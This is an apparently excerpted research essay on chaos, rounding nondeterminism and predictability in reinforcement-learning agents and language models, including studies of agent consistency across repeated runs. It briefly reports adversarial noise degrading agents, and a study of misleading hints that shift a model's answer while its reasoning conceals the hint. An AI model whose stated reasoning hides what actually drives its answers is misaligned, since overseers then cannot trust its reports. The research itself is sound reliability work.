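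At a boundary between two actions, however, an arbitrarily small difference in the situation can immediately produce a completely different action, because, as Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out, greedy choice is a discontinuous step function. Discrete choices therefore hide most small errors but magnify the few that cross a boundary. Attackers can also look for boundaries on purpose. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier experiments in which a little carefully chosen noise made trained agents perform badly.

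The share of cases in which measurement error leaves the outcome in doubt depends on the shape of the boundary between outcomes. If the boundary is smooth, this share is proportional to the error $\epsilon$, so halving the error halves the number of doubtful cases. This should hold for one pass through an ordinary neural network once the error is small enough.

Over a long run, the observer may want to predict which final result a starting point leads to, such as whether a robot ends up standing or on the ground. The boundary between the two sets of starting points can be fractal, with fine structure at every scale. The share of starting points whose result is in doubt then shrinks only as $\epsilon^u$, where $\epsilon$ is the measurement error and $u$ is below 1. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) gives the example of $u = 0.1$, where reducing this share tenfold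 requires measurements $10^{10}$ times as precise. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) finds that the same reduction requires $10^{5.6}$, or about 400,000, times the precision in a mathematical model of linked neurons. Neither example involves a learned agent, but both show that better measurement can help very little even when the observer only needs to predict which of a few results will occur.

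To test an agent for chaos, one therefore has to examine it together with its environment. Each action changes the next situation, and the next situation determines the next action. If $f$ is the environment's rule and $\pi$ a policy that always picks the same action in the same state $s$, the combined system is

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big).$$

Whether small differences grow or shrink in this loop depends on both the policy and the environment, so the same policy can be stable in one environment and chaotic in another.

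### Measurements on trained control policies

Young and Pugeault measured the exponents of such loops in seven simulated control tasks. In the three simple tasks, an agent moves a point to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up. In the four harder ones, it makes a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, or makes a simplified cheetah run. The agents were trained with three standard methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Young and Pugeault shifted the starting state by $10^{-4}$, tracked how the difference grew over 1,000 steps, and averaged over 20 starting states for each of three separately trained agents per method and task.

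An agent that did nothing had an exponent of zero in every task, so any chaos came from the trained policies' control of the body. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents in the three simple tasks, so small disturbances died out. All three methods had positive exponents in the four harder tasks. The sum of all the exponents, one for each direction in which states can differ, was negative in those tasks. A small cloud of states therefore stretched in some directions while its total volume shrank, as expected for chaotic motion that stays within bounds.

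In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, a difference that sensors on a real robot are probably not accurate enough to detect. The SAC agent's runs diverged significantly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied widely.

These results support Musiolik's claim that chaos can arise in learned agents and is more common in complex tasks, but not the idea that the number of inputs determines how chaotic an agent is. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in the simple tasks, where the state is only four numbers. The walker and the cheetah are both described by 18 numbers, but Dreamer's exponent was 0.161 for walking and 0.034 for the cheetah. At those rates, an error would grow a thousandfold in about 43 steps for walking and about 200 for the cheetah.

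The reward seems to matter a lot. The simple tasks reward the agent for holding the system in one place, so it has a reason to correct every disturbance. A reward for walking may depend only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the agent can let the rest of the body move in any way. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) tested whether a different reward would remove the chaos. They ran each trained agent from 128 starting points, chose the run with the highest reward, and trained the agent further to stay close to that run and move along it. The table shows the results for SAC and, for each exponent, the number of steps an error would take to grow a thousandfold.

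| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 160 | 1,900 |
| Walker, walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Walker, run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 82 | 650 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 110 | 1,200 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 36 | 2,000 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 34 | 1,700 |

All the exponents are still positive, but in five of the six tasks an error would now take longer than the 1,000-step run to grow a thousandfold. Performance hardly declined, and on the humanoid tasks it improved slightly, apparently because the more stable robot fell over less often. Designers can therefore partly choose how chaotic an agent is. *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already found something similar with another measure. Changing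 the reward made the agents' paths much less fractal without a large loss of performance.

The evidence is weaker for PPO, another common training method. Young and Pugeault describe the reduction as about tenfold for both methods, but their figures for PPO show about a threefold reduction at best, and a slight increase on the walker's walking task. PPO's exponents on the humanoid tasks were low from the start, but so were its rewards, between 12 and 84 out of a possible 1,000. A robot that has fallen over is probably easy to predict, so a low exponent alone doesn't indicate good control.

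Agents that choose between a few distinct actions can also be stable. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a network with memory to cross random 10 × 10 mazes by moving up, down, left or right. It reached the goal in 96% of new mazes and often settled into a repeating loop of positions and internal states. When Li and Liu disturbed this loop slightly, the most common exponent was about −0.004, compared with +0.028 for an untrained network. Training made the system less sensitive, but only weakly stable, since a disturbance takes about 170 steps to shrink by half at −0.004.

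Chaos can affect an agent's total reward as well as its path. Wang and colleagues study agents that value a reward $t$ steps away at $\gamma^t$ of its full amount, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. They prove that if the exponent is greater than $-\ln\gamma$, the total can depend on the starting state in a fractal way. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is about 0.01, and most of the SAC agents exceeded it before their extra training. With the same $\gamma$ and an exponent of 0.1, cutting the uncertainty about the total reward tenfold could require measuring the starting state about $10^{10}$ times as precisely. This is a worst case for runs that never end. For runs of limited length in a smooth environment, the total varies smoothly with the policy's settings, though it may vary very steeply.

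All these measurements come from simulations, mostly of a few walking and balancing tasks, so they do not establish how common chaos is among learned agents in general, and language models need separate tests. They do show that Musiolik's conclusion holds for some agents, but the conclusion must specify how far ahead the prediction is made. With an exponent of 0.2, an observer may have no idea what the humanoid's motors will do a hundred steps from now and still predict the next step almost perfectly. By measuring again at every step, the observer can predict each of those hundred actions shortly before it happens. That is enough warning only if someone can intervene in the time available.

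Musiolik's advice to use statistical models doesn't depend on chaos, because it is just as sensible for an agent that draws its actions at random. In a chaotic system, the frequencies of outcomes are often much steadier than the individual path.

### Would it look like free will?

Musiolik is right that an observer who sees only behaviour may be unable to tell chaos from free choice. But that observer would have the same difficulty with the left-or-right agent built on the logistic map, which nobody would credit with free will. Predictability doesn't rule out freedom either. We can predict that an honest judge will refuse a bribe, and this hardly makes the refusal less free.

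An observer who can save the complete state of an agent and its simulated environment can test whether the agent is deterministic by restarting both many times. If the agent does the same thing every time, its behaviour is deterministic, however erratic it looked from outside. Many philosophers hold that free will is impossible in a deterministic world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sensitivity to small differences would not provide the kind of freedom they have in mind.

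Some writers have suggested that chaos in the brain could magnify random quantum events until they affect a person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a change in one neuron is unlikely to have much effect, because so many neurons work in parallel. Such magnification is even less plausible in a learned agent on an ordinary computer, since engineers design digital circuits to suppress small fluctuations.

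## How small differences change what language models do

Digital circuits suppress fluctuations in voltage, but a computer still stores each number with a limited number of digits, so most additions inside a language model introduce a small rounding error. These errors matter for prediction because they can differ when the same model processes the same prompt on another machine, or on the same machine at a busier time. As a result, the model can produce a completely different text even under greedy choice.

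### From a rounding error to a different word

The errors differ because a computer's result depends on the order in which it adds numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that distance, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

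A language model computes most of its internal values by adding up many products, often thousands. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, split such a sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the subtotals. How they split it depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many requests the server handles at once.

The resulting errors pass through the network and slightly change the scores of the candidate tokens. Usually the top token is far enough ahead that it stays first, but if the top two are nearly tied, a small change can swap them. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

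Once two runs of a model produce different tokens, their later inputs also differ, because each token becomes part of the context for all later tokens. A single changed word can therefore lead the model to a different line of reasoning.

### Server load and hardware

A chatbot can give two different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, as The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* illustrates with DeepSeek 3.1. In a 2025 post, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, argued that the common explanation for this is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the answers differ because a GPU's parallel threads add their results in the order they finish, which is unpredictable. Willison (2025) quotes the post's observation that calculating a token usually involves no additions of this kind.

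He and colleagues attribute the variation to server load instead. A server combines requests from many users into a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the software splits its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. When more people use the service, the batches grow and the rounding errors change. This variation can arise without any randomness inside the machine, but it is effectively random to users because they can't see how many other people are sending requests.

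He and colleagues also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that this slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and that results still differ between types of GPU.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size affect the output of language models. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. All runs used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

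| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the fractional digits | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |

Nine percentage points is about three problems out of 30. On a larger set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The two models that don't reason at length varied much less on the competition problems, with standard deviations under 2 percentage points in BF16. They could write at most 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models. A longer text has more places where two tokens might be nearly tied, and Yuan and colleagues also found that near-ties were common in reasoning models. Using FP32 avoids most of this variation, but it doubles the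 memory and time that a model needs.

Rounding also affects models that sample their tokens at random, even with a fixed random seed. When scores on the 30 competition problems were averaged over 16 runs, their standard deviation across configurations was at most 1.7 percentage points in BF16. Resampling all the tokens could produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.3 points, so rounding seems to do little more here than replace one random sample with another.

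Some apparent hardware effects are caused by differences in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 contains the current date. When their experiments ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to produce different texts on different GPUs. They kept the date constant for their reported results.

### How often a model is close to a tie

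Whether a rounding difference changes a token depends on the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates. If the margin is $g$, the leading token is $e^g$ times as likely as the runner-up. Cooper and colleagues recorded the margin for 2.6 million tokens from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and at 4 the leading token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. About 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, where the leading token is at most 11% more likely, and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001.

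For small margins, the share of tokens with a margin below $x$ was roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. A different GPU changes the margin by some amount $\Delta$. The leading token changes only if $\Delta$ is larger than the margin and has the right sign, which gives a probability per token of about

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|\Delta|,$$

and a probability of $1-(1-p)^L$ that two texts of $L$ tokens differ somewhere.

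In BF16, the median $|\Delta|$ between GPU types was 0.063. With $\rho = 0.1$, about 0.3% of tokens would change. Two runs would differ within the first 100 tokens about 27% of the time, and within the first 1,000 about 96% of the time. Cooper and colleagues' own calculation uses the full distributions of margins and shifts. Its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is good for such a simple model. The team tested three types of GPU on four sets of questions, and between 31% and 100% of questions produced different texts on at least two of the GPU types.

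Based on these numbers, a copy of an agent that runs on another type of GPU will probably start to write a different text from the agent's after a few hundred tokens. But if an observer gives the copy the agent's actual text so far before every prediction, the copy should still get about 99.7% of the next tokens right.

Making the arithmetic ten times more precise makes these changes ten times rarer, but they always remain possible. When Yuan and colleagues' software calculated in FP32, the median shift fell to about 0.00002 and at most 0.51% of questions produced different texts. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in the network's largest calculations, and then only one question in the experiment produced different texts. At one token, the two leading candidates were exactly tied on one type of GPU and 0.000004 apart on the other two, because the order of addition was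 not fixed in one part of the network.

Anyone who runs the model can therefore remove nearly all of this unpredictability by accepting slower arithmetic, at least for models of this size. A commercial chatbot provider has little reason to do so for ordinary conversations, and its customers can't do it themselves.

### Very small changes to the input

Rounding can also make a difference disappear. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They then compared the network's final internal state, from which it computes the scores of the next token. They distinguish three regimes:

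- In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the final state is identical to the last bit. For one prompt in 32-bit arithmetic, this happened below about $10^{-10}$.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives but rounding errors outweigh it. The effect is then about equally large whichever way the researchers change the input.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and some directions matter much more than others, as the mathematics of the network predicts.

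When Islam and colleagues increased a change in very small steps, the final state stayed the same over long stretches and then jumped suddenly. They measured instability as the change in the final state divided by the size of the step. The median was exactly zero for both models, while the mean was between 260,000 and 8.8 million.

Small jumps in the final state can produce this enormous mean instability, because instability is the size of the jump divided by the size of the step. If a step of $10^{-10}$ moves the final state by 0.0001, the instability of that step is a million. The largest drift that Islam and colleagues report is 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the average logit margin was unchanged to four decimal places. Most of these jumps probably had no effect on the next token.

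Small differences can change which token a model ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", for which one token is normally the clear favourite, and altered its internal representation until the top two tokens were almost equal. They then tested a grid of points around this one, spaced $10^{-10}$ apart. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, which divided the grid into about 800 separate regions. This shows how irregular the boundary between two tokens is up close, but Cooper and colleagues' margins are better evidence of how often a model comes near such a boundary.

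The speckled pattern probably comes from rounding, since the same effects moved to much smaller scales in 64-bit arithmetic, though Islam and colleagues call this geometry fractal. When they averaged 100 runs with a little random noise, the measured sensitivity in one direction also fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical value of 615. The underlying network seems fairly smooth, apart from small rounding errors.

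They also suggest that rounding causes many of the failures of systems where several agents work together, but they did not test any such system.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed the effects of such changes through whole texts. Using a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and greedy decoding, they changed the internal representation of a prompt by about 0.0004 and compared the resulting text with the original. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with exactly the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly diverged.

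The 90% partly reflects the experiment's design, because Jaca and colleagues chose changes small enough not to alter the first token. The sudden jump is more informative, and it fits the explanation that a small difference has no visible effect until the model must choose between nearly tied options.

They also limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to, that is, use when choosing the next one.

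| Attention window | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged, because nothing carried the change forward |
| Very small | They diverged almost immediately |
| Intermediate | They never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt |
| Large | They diverged after a delay |

A difference can therefore disappear if the text stays the same for long enough. Differences caused by hardware are unlikely to disappear this way in ordinary use, because the whole prompt normally stays in the model's context and new rounding errors arise at every token.

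### A model that receives its own averaged output

In the clearest case of chaos in a language model, the model does not write text in the usual way. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave a model a fixed prompt followed by a single input vector $x$. The model computes a probability $p_t(x)$ for each possible next token $t$. Instead of choosing one token, Jones averaged the vectors $e_t$ that represent all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

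$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\, e_t.$$

This average then replaces $x$, and the process repeats. In Jones's loop, the context stays the same length and the input can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the usual mathematics of chaos applies. Ordinary generation is a different system because the model receives one definite token at a time and the context keeps growing.

Jones studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and varied the temperature and a steering vector added inside the network. At some settings the loop repeated itself. In one case, the most probable tokens at each step spelled out "The existence" over and over. At a nearby setting, the loop alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence", with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

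Rounding affected the chaotic loops much more than the repeating ones. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones. The two runs of a chaotic loop separated at about the time predicted from their exponents. When Jones kept the shape of the calculation fixed, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit, so the change in batching caused the differences.

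In BF16, however, nearly all the loops, including the repeating ones, separated within one or two steps. The distinction is therefore much less useful in BF16, which many real systems use.

As the steering changes, a repeating loop such as "is it is it" can vanish, but the system still moves slowly near where the loop was and may repeat the phrase many times before it leaves. Jones calculated from the network's derivatives how long this passage would take, and fixed the forecasts before running the tests. In 42 of 48 cases, the forecast was right to within one pass through the loop. The other six passages, all near the same vanished loop, were 3 to 5% shorter than predicted.

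A loop can also be chaotic without the text showing it. Jones found 182 chaotic loops along one line of settings, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated perfectly for all 2,000 measured steps. The probabilities in those loops never settled into a repeating pattern, but they didn't change enough to alter the repeating sequence of most probable tokens.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

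Jones's loop is chaotic. It is deterministic and bounded, its Lyapunov exponents are positive, and it goes from repetition to chaos in the same numerical pattern as simple equations such as the logistic map.

Calling ordinary text generation chaotic is misleading. The definition of the Lyapunov exponent requires starting differences that can be made arbitrarily small, but two different texts must differ by at least one token. Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show signs of chaos, but they acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust global estimate of the exponent. Exponential growth also usually fitted their data poorly. They propose instead counting the tokens until the first difference, which seems a better measure.

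Extra precision also helps much more with a language model than with a chaotic system such as the weather. In a chaotic system, measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds a fixed number of steps to the forecast. By the formula based on logit margins, making a model's arithmetic ten times more precise multiplies the expected number of tokens before the first difference by ten. This number is about 300 in BF16 and about a million with the FP32 shift of 0.00002.

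A language model is sensitive to small differences when its top choices for the next token are nearly tied. This still makes it very hard to predict a long text word for word without knowing the hardware and the server load. Texts that differ in wording may or may not reach the same result.

### A formula for when output turns bad

Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported in October 2026 that Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, had found a formula for predicting when a model's output will suddenly change. Their paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October.

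It belongs to a series that began with Johnson and Huo's *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). That paper derives an exact formula for a single attention head, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) adds that a model's many layers can amplify the change. The *Patterns* paper is probably a version of one of two 2026 preprints, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* and Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*.

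The idea is simple. Let $B$ be a vector that represents the desirable output, $D$ one that represents the undesirable output, and $r$ the model's current internal state. The model prefers whichever output has the larger product with $r$, so the output tips when

$$r \cdot (D - B) = 0.$$

This is a logit margin of zero between the two outputs. To forecast when it will happen, one needs to know how $r$ changes as the model writes. In the simplest case, $r$ is a mixture of the prompt $P$, with weight $L$, and the desirable output written so far, with weight $1 - L$. Substituting this into the condition gives

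$$L = \frac{B \cdot (D-B)}{(P-B)\cdot(B-D)}.$$

*Competition for attention* uses this equation for a complete model, where $L$ has to summarise what happens in all the layers.

Suppose that $P\cdot(D-B) = -0.6$, so the prompt favours the desirable output, and $B\cdot(D-B) = 0.2$, so each desirable token slightly favours the undesirable output. The two outputs tie when the prompt's share of the weight is $L = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. If the prompt has five tokens and the model weights every token equally, the prompt's share falls to a quarter after 15 desirable tokens, and the model then switches to the undesirable output. Adding text that points towards $D$ makes the switch happen sooner, and adding text that points away from $D$ delays it.

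The evidence is much weaker than the headline suggests. *Competition for attention* tests an approximate version of the formula on 18 combinations of model and prompt. The approximation correctly predicted whether the output would tip immediately or later in 16 of them, but always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13. A forecaster with an average accuracy of 13 in 18 would get at least 16 right by luck about 9% of the time. The paper reports a much smaller probability, 0.0003, but that is for 15 correct predictions out of 16, after leaving out two borderline cases, and it compares the formula with a coin toss.

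In *Fusion-fission forecasts*, Johnson and Huo report that about 90% of their forecasts were correct across seven models. These models have between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. As the 18 cases show, a high success rate means little unless we know how often a simple guess would be right.

The formula also requires someone to choose vectors for the desirable and undesirable outputs in advance. This may be reasonable when two short answers compete, but dangerous advice can take many forms, and a harmful plan can use only harmless-looking words. Tipping is defined as happening at a tie, so rounding could move the exact point where a real model changes its answer.

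Calculating these vectors requires access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access can usually run the model on the conversation so far and read what it writes. The formula would be more useful if it could identify risky conversations before they happened, but checking whether it can would require testing it on conversations whose later messages nobody had written yet.

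## What stays predictable when the path does not

An observer can lose track of a system's state and still know a lot about the system. Someone who knows the starting value of the logistic map, $x \to 4x(1-x)$, to ten decimal places can follow it for about 30 steps. They cannot predict the value of $x$ at step 1,000, but they can still say that there is about a 20% chance that it will exceed 0.9.

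This figure comes from the same angle that explained the map's chaos. If we write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, each step doubles the angle and folds it back if it passes 90 degrees. Doubling spreads the angles over twice the range, and folding lays the two halves on top of each other. If all angles are equally likely before a step, they are therefore equally likely after it. In terms of $x$, this even spread becomes the density

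$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}},$$

and the share of time that $x$ spends above 0.9 is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.205.$$

The map's values cluster near the ends of its range. They fall below 0.1 as often as above 0.9, but are between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6% of the time. The runs from 0.300 and 0.301 had clearly separated by step 7, yet over 10,000 steps each should be above 0.9 for 20.5% of the steps, give or take a percentage point. Some starting values are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the map leaves unchanged at every step, but the chance of picking one at random is zero.

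Weather and climate differ in the same way. Forecasters can't predict the temperature in Berlin on a given afternoon next July, but they can safely say that July will be warmer than January and estimate roughly how often an afternoon will pass 30 degrees. A climate forecast describes the distribution from which each day's weather comes, so it doesn't need to track individual storms.

Such forecasts work only if the process stays the same. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.2, $x$ can never exceed 0.8 after the first step, and the share of time above 0.9 falls from 20% to zero. We could not predict this from records of the old map. Global warming has made temperature records from a century ago a poor guide to the frequency of heatwaves, and a model update or a new type of customer could make past records of the complaints agent a poor guide to its decisions.

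The observer also needs enough data, which for agents usually means many separate runs. One long run of the logistic map is as good as many short ones, because the map keeps returning to every part of its range. But a walking robot that falls over may stay on the ground, so one long run could show only one of its possible outcomes. Most agents' runs also end after a limited number of steps.

### Averaging and self-correction

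Averaging alone can make results steadier than paths. Suppose the complaints agent grants a refund in 80% of cases and the cases are independent. In 1,000 cases, the share of refunds will be between 77.5% and 82.5% about 95% of the time. But this doesn't help a customer predict their own refund, because the chance in any single case is still 80%.

An agent that pursues a goal can also correct its deviations. A driver who misses a turn takes the next one and still reaches the airport. The result of even a single run is then predictable, which is why people can be more confident that a strong chess player will win than that the player will make any particular move.

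Correction keeps errors from accumulating over long runs. Suppose each step pushes a robot one centimetre to the left or right at random. After 100 steps, its position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and after 10,000 steps, 100 cm. If the robot removes half of its deviation before each step, the standard deviation is only about 1.2 cm, however long it walks. Correction works only for mistakes that the agent notices and can undo. The agent can't undo deleting a database or making a push that leaves a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable.

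We can repeat one task to tell whether stability comes only from averaging or also from the agent correcting itself. If it comes only from averaging, the runs will end in different results, and only the frequency of each result will be steady. If the agent corrects itself, the runs will take different routes to the same result.

### Repeating the same task

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports such an experiment with six language models and 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, which gave 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the differences came from the models.

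The experiment compared the order of tools in each pair of runs by counting how many tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The average score was 0.87, where 1 means that the sequences are identical. Agreement on the details that the agents filled in, such as dates and search terms, averaged 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. As hypothesized, runs agreed more on tools than on details. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, reduced agreement on both.

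Overall, 77% of runs were correct. When a model used nearly the same sequence of tools every time (a similarity score of at least 0.90), it was correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Agreement on details had little connection with success, probably because many differences didn't matter. For example, a search that ignores capital letters gives the same result for "Alice" and "alice".

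The paper suggests that operators could monitor only the first two tool calls, since 60% of the runs that diverged did so in those calls. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, which left few later steps at which runs could diverge. Difficult tasks may also make agents both inconsistent and wrong, in which case the inconsistency would not be causing the failures.

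*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) examined this second possibility. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the models could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The table shows how much the paths varied, and what happens if one runs the agent three times and accepts an answer only when all three agree.

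| Model | Different action sequences in ten runs | Correct in one run | Three runs agreed | Correct when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |

Llama took almost twice as many different paths as GPT-5, but its answers were about as consistent. Gemini's answers were the most consistent, even though it took more paths than Claude or GPT-5. Across these four models, the variety of paths is a poor predictor of how consistent the answers are. Some of the disagreements between answers may only be differences in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" and "Pasek & Paul".

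Within each model, however, more varied paths went with lower accuracy. Accuracy was 82 to 87% on questions where a model took at most two paths, and 41 to 65% where it took four or more. Difficulty explains much of this gap. Among questions that were generally easy for the models, the gap shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Disagreement between runs still predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings in all three models where this was tested, which fits the poor self-forecasts on programming tasks described earlier.

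Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. On 5.5 to 10% of questions, depending on the model, an agent took nearly the same path every time and usually gave the wrong answer. This also limits what voting can achieve. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.1%. It would have risen to about 90% if each run had an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, so the failures must be concentrated on certain questions. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action often commits the agent to a wrong answer instead of being corrected later.

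Counting different sequences can't show whether runs come back together after they separate. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* proposes a measure that tracks this turn by turn. The measure adapts the reinforcement learning idea that two situations are similar if they lead to equivalent behaviour, so two runs can be close even if their wording differs.

### Which steps change the answer

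An observer who can restart a model in the middle of its reasoning can find out when the answer becomes predictable. The observer cuts the reasoning after some sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts the answers. If the model gives the right answer in 60% of continuations that start just before a sentence and 95% of those that start just after it, that sentence mattered a lot. If the frequencies stay the same, the sentence probably made little difference to the answer.

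*Thought Branches* (2025) used this method to study hidden influences on a model's answers. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then sampled 100 continuations from successive points in the text to measure how much the reasoning up to each point had shifted the answer.

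*Thought Anchors* (2025) found that in two small reasoning models, sentences that set out a plan, or that express or deal with uncertainty, changed the distribution of answers more than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. This would make sense if the plan determines which calculation the model does, and there are many ways to write out the same calculation.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes one case in which an answer became settled early. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 67,000 characters of reasoning about a geometry problem and reached the correct answer, 588. The researchers sampled 16 continuations from each line break. In the first quarter of the text, the model repeatedly made and fixed mistakes in calculating an area, and the share of correct continuations varied between 62% and 100%. Later it settled at 100%. Getting 16 correct continuations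 out of 16 is compatible with a true chance of success as low as 83%, but a long series of such results makes a chance close to 100% much more likely.

Six of the ten places where the model was most uncertain about its next token were in the later, settled part of the text, where the alternatives were only different ways to say the same thing. So the rounding errors described earlier could easily have changed the later text without changing the answer. The same rounding error in the first quarter might have changed the answer. One solution to one problem can't show how common this is, but it does show that uncertainty about the next token is a poor measure of uncertainty about the result.

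### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time. Mehta cites an earlier result on simulated customer-service tasks, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of single attempts but in all of eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. That second figure would be 1.7% if every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, and 60% if GPT-4o always failed the same tasks. The observed 25% lies between these, so the failures were evidently only partly concentrated on the same tasks.

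In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical method to separate these kinds of failure. It splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors on every run and 1 if the errors average to zero.

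Suppose we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the target is always 1. The table compares two models that are both wrong 30% of the time.

| | Always wrong on the same 30% of questions | Wrong 30% of the time on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.7 |

The model in the left column scores 0 every time on its bad questions, so its squared bias on each of them is 1 and its variance is 0. The model in the right column averages 0.7 on every question, so its squared bias is $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and its variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

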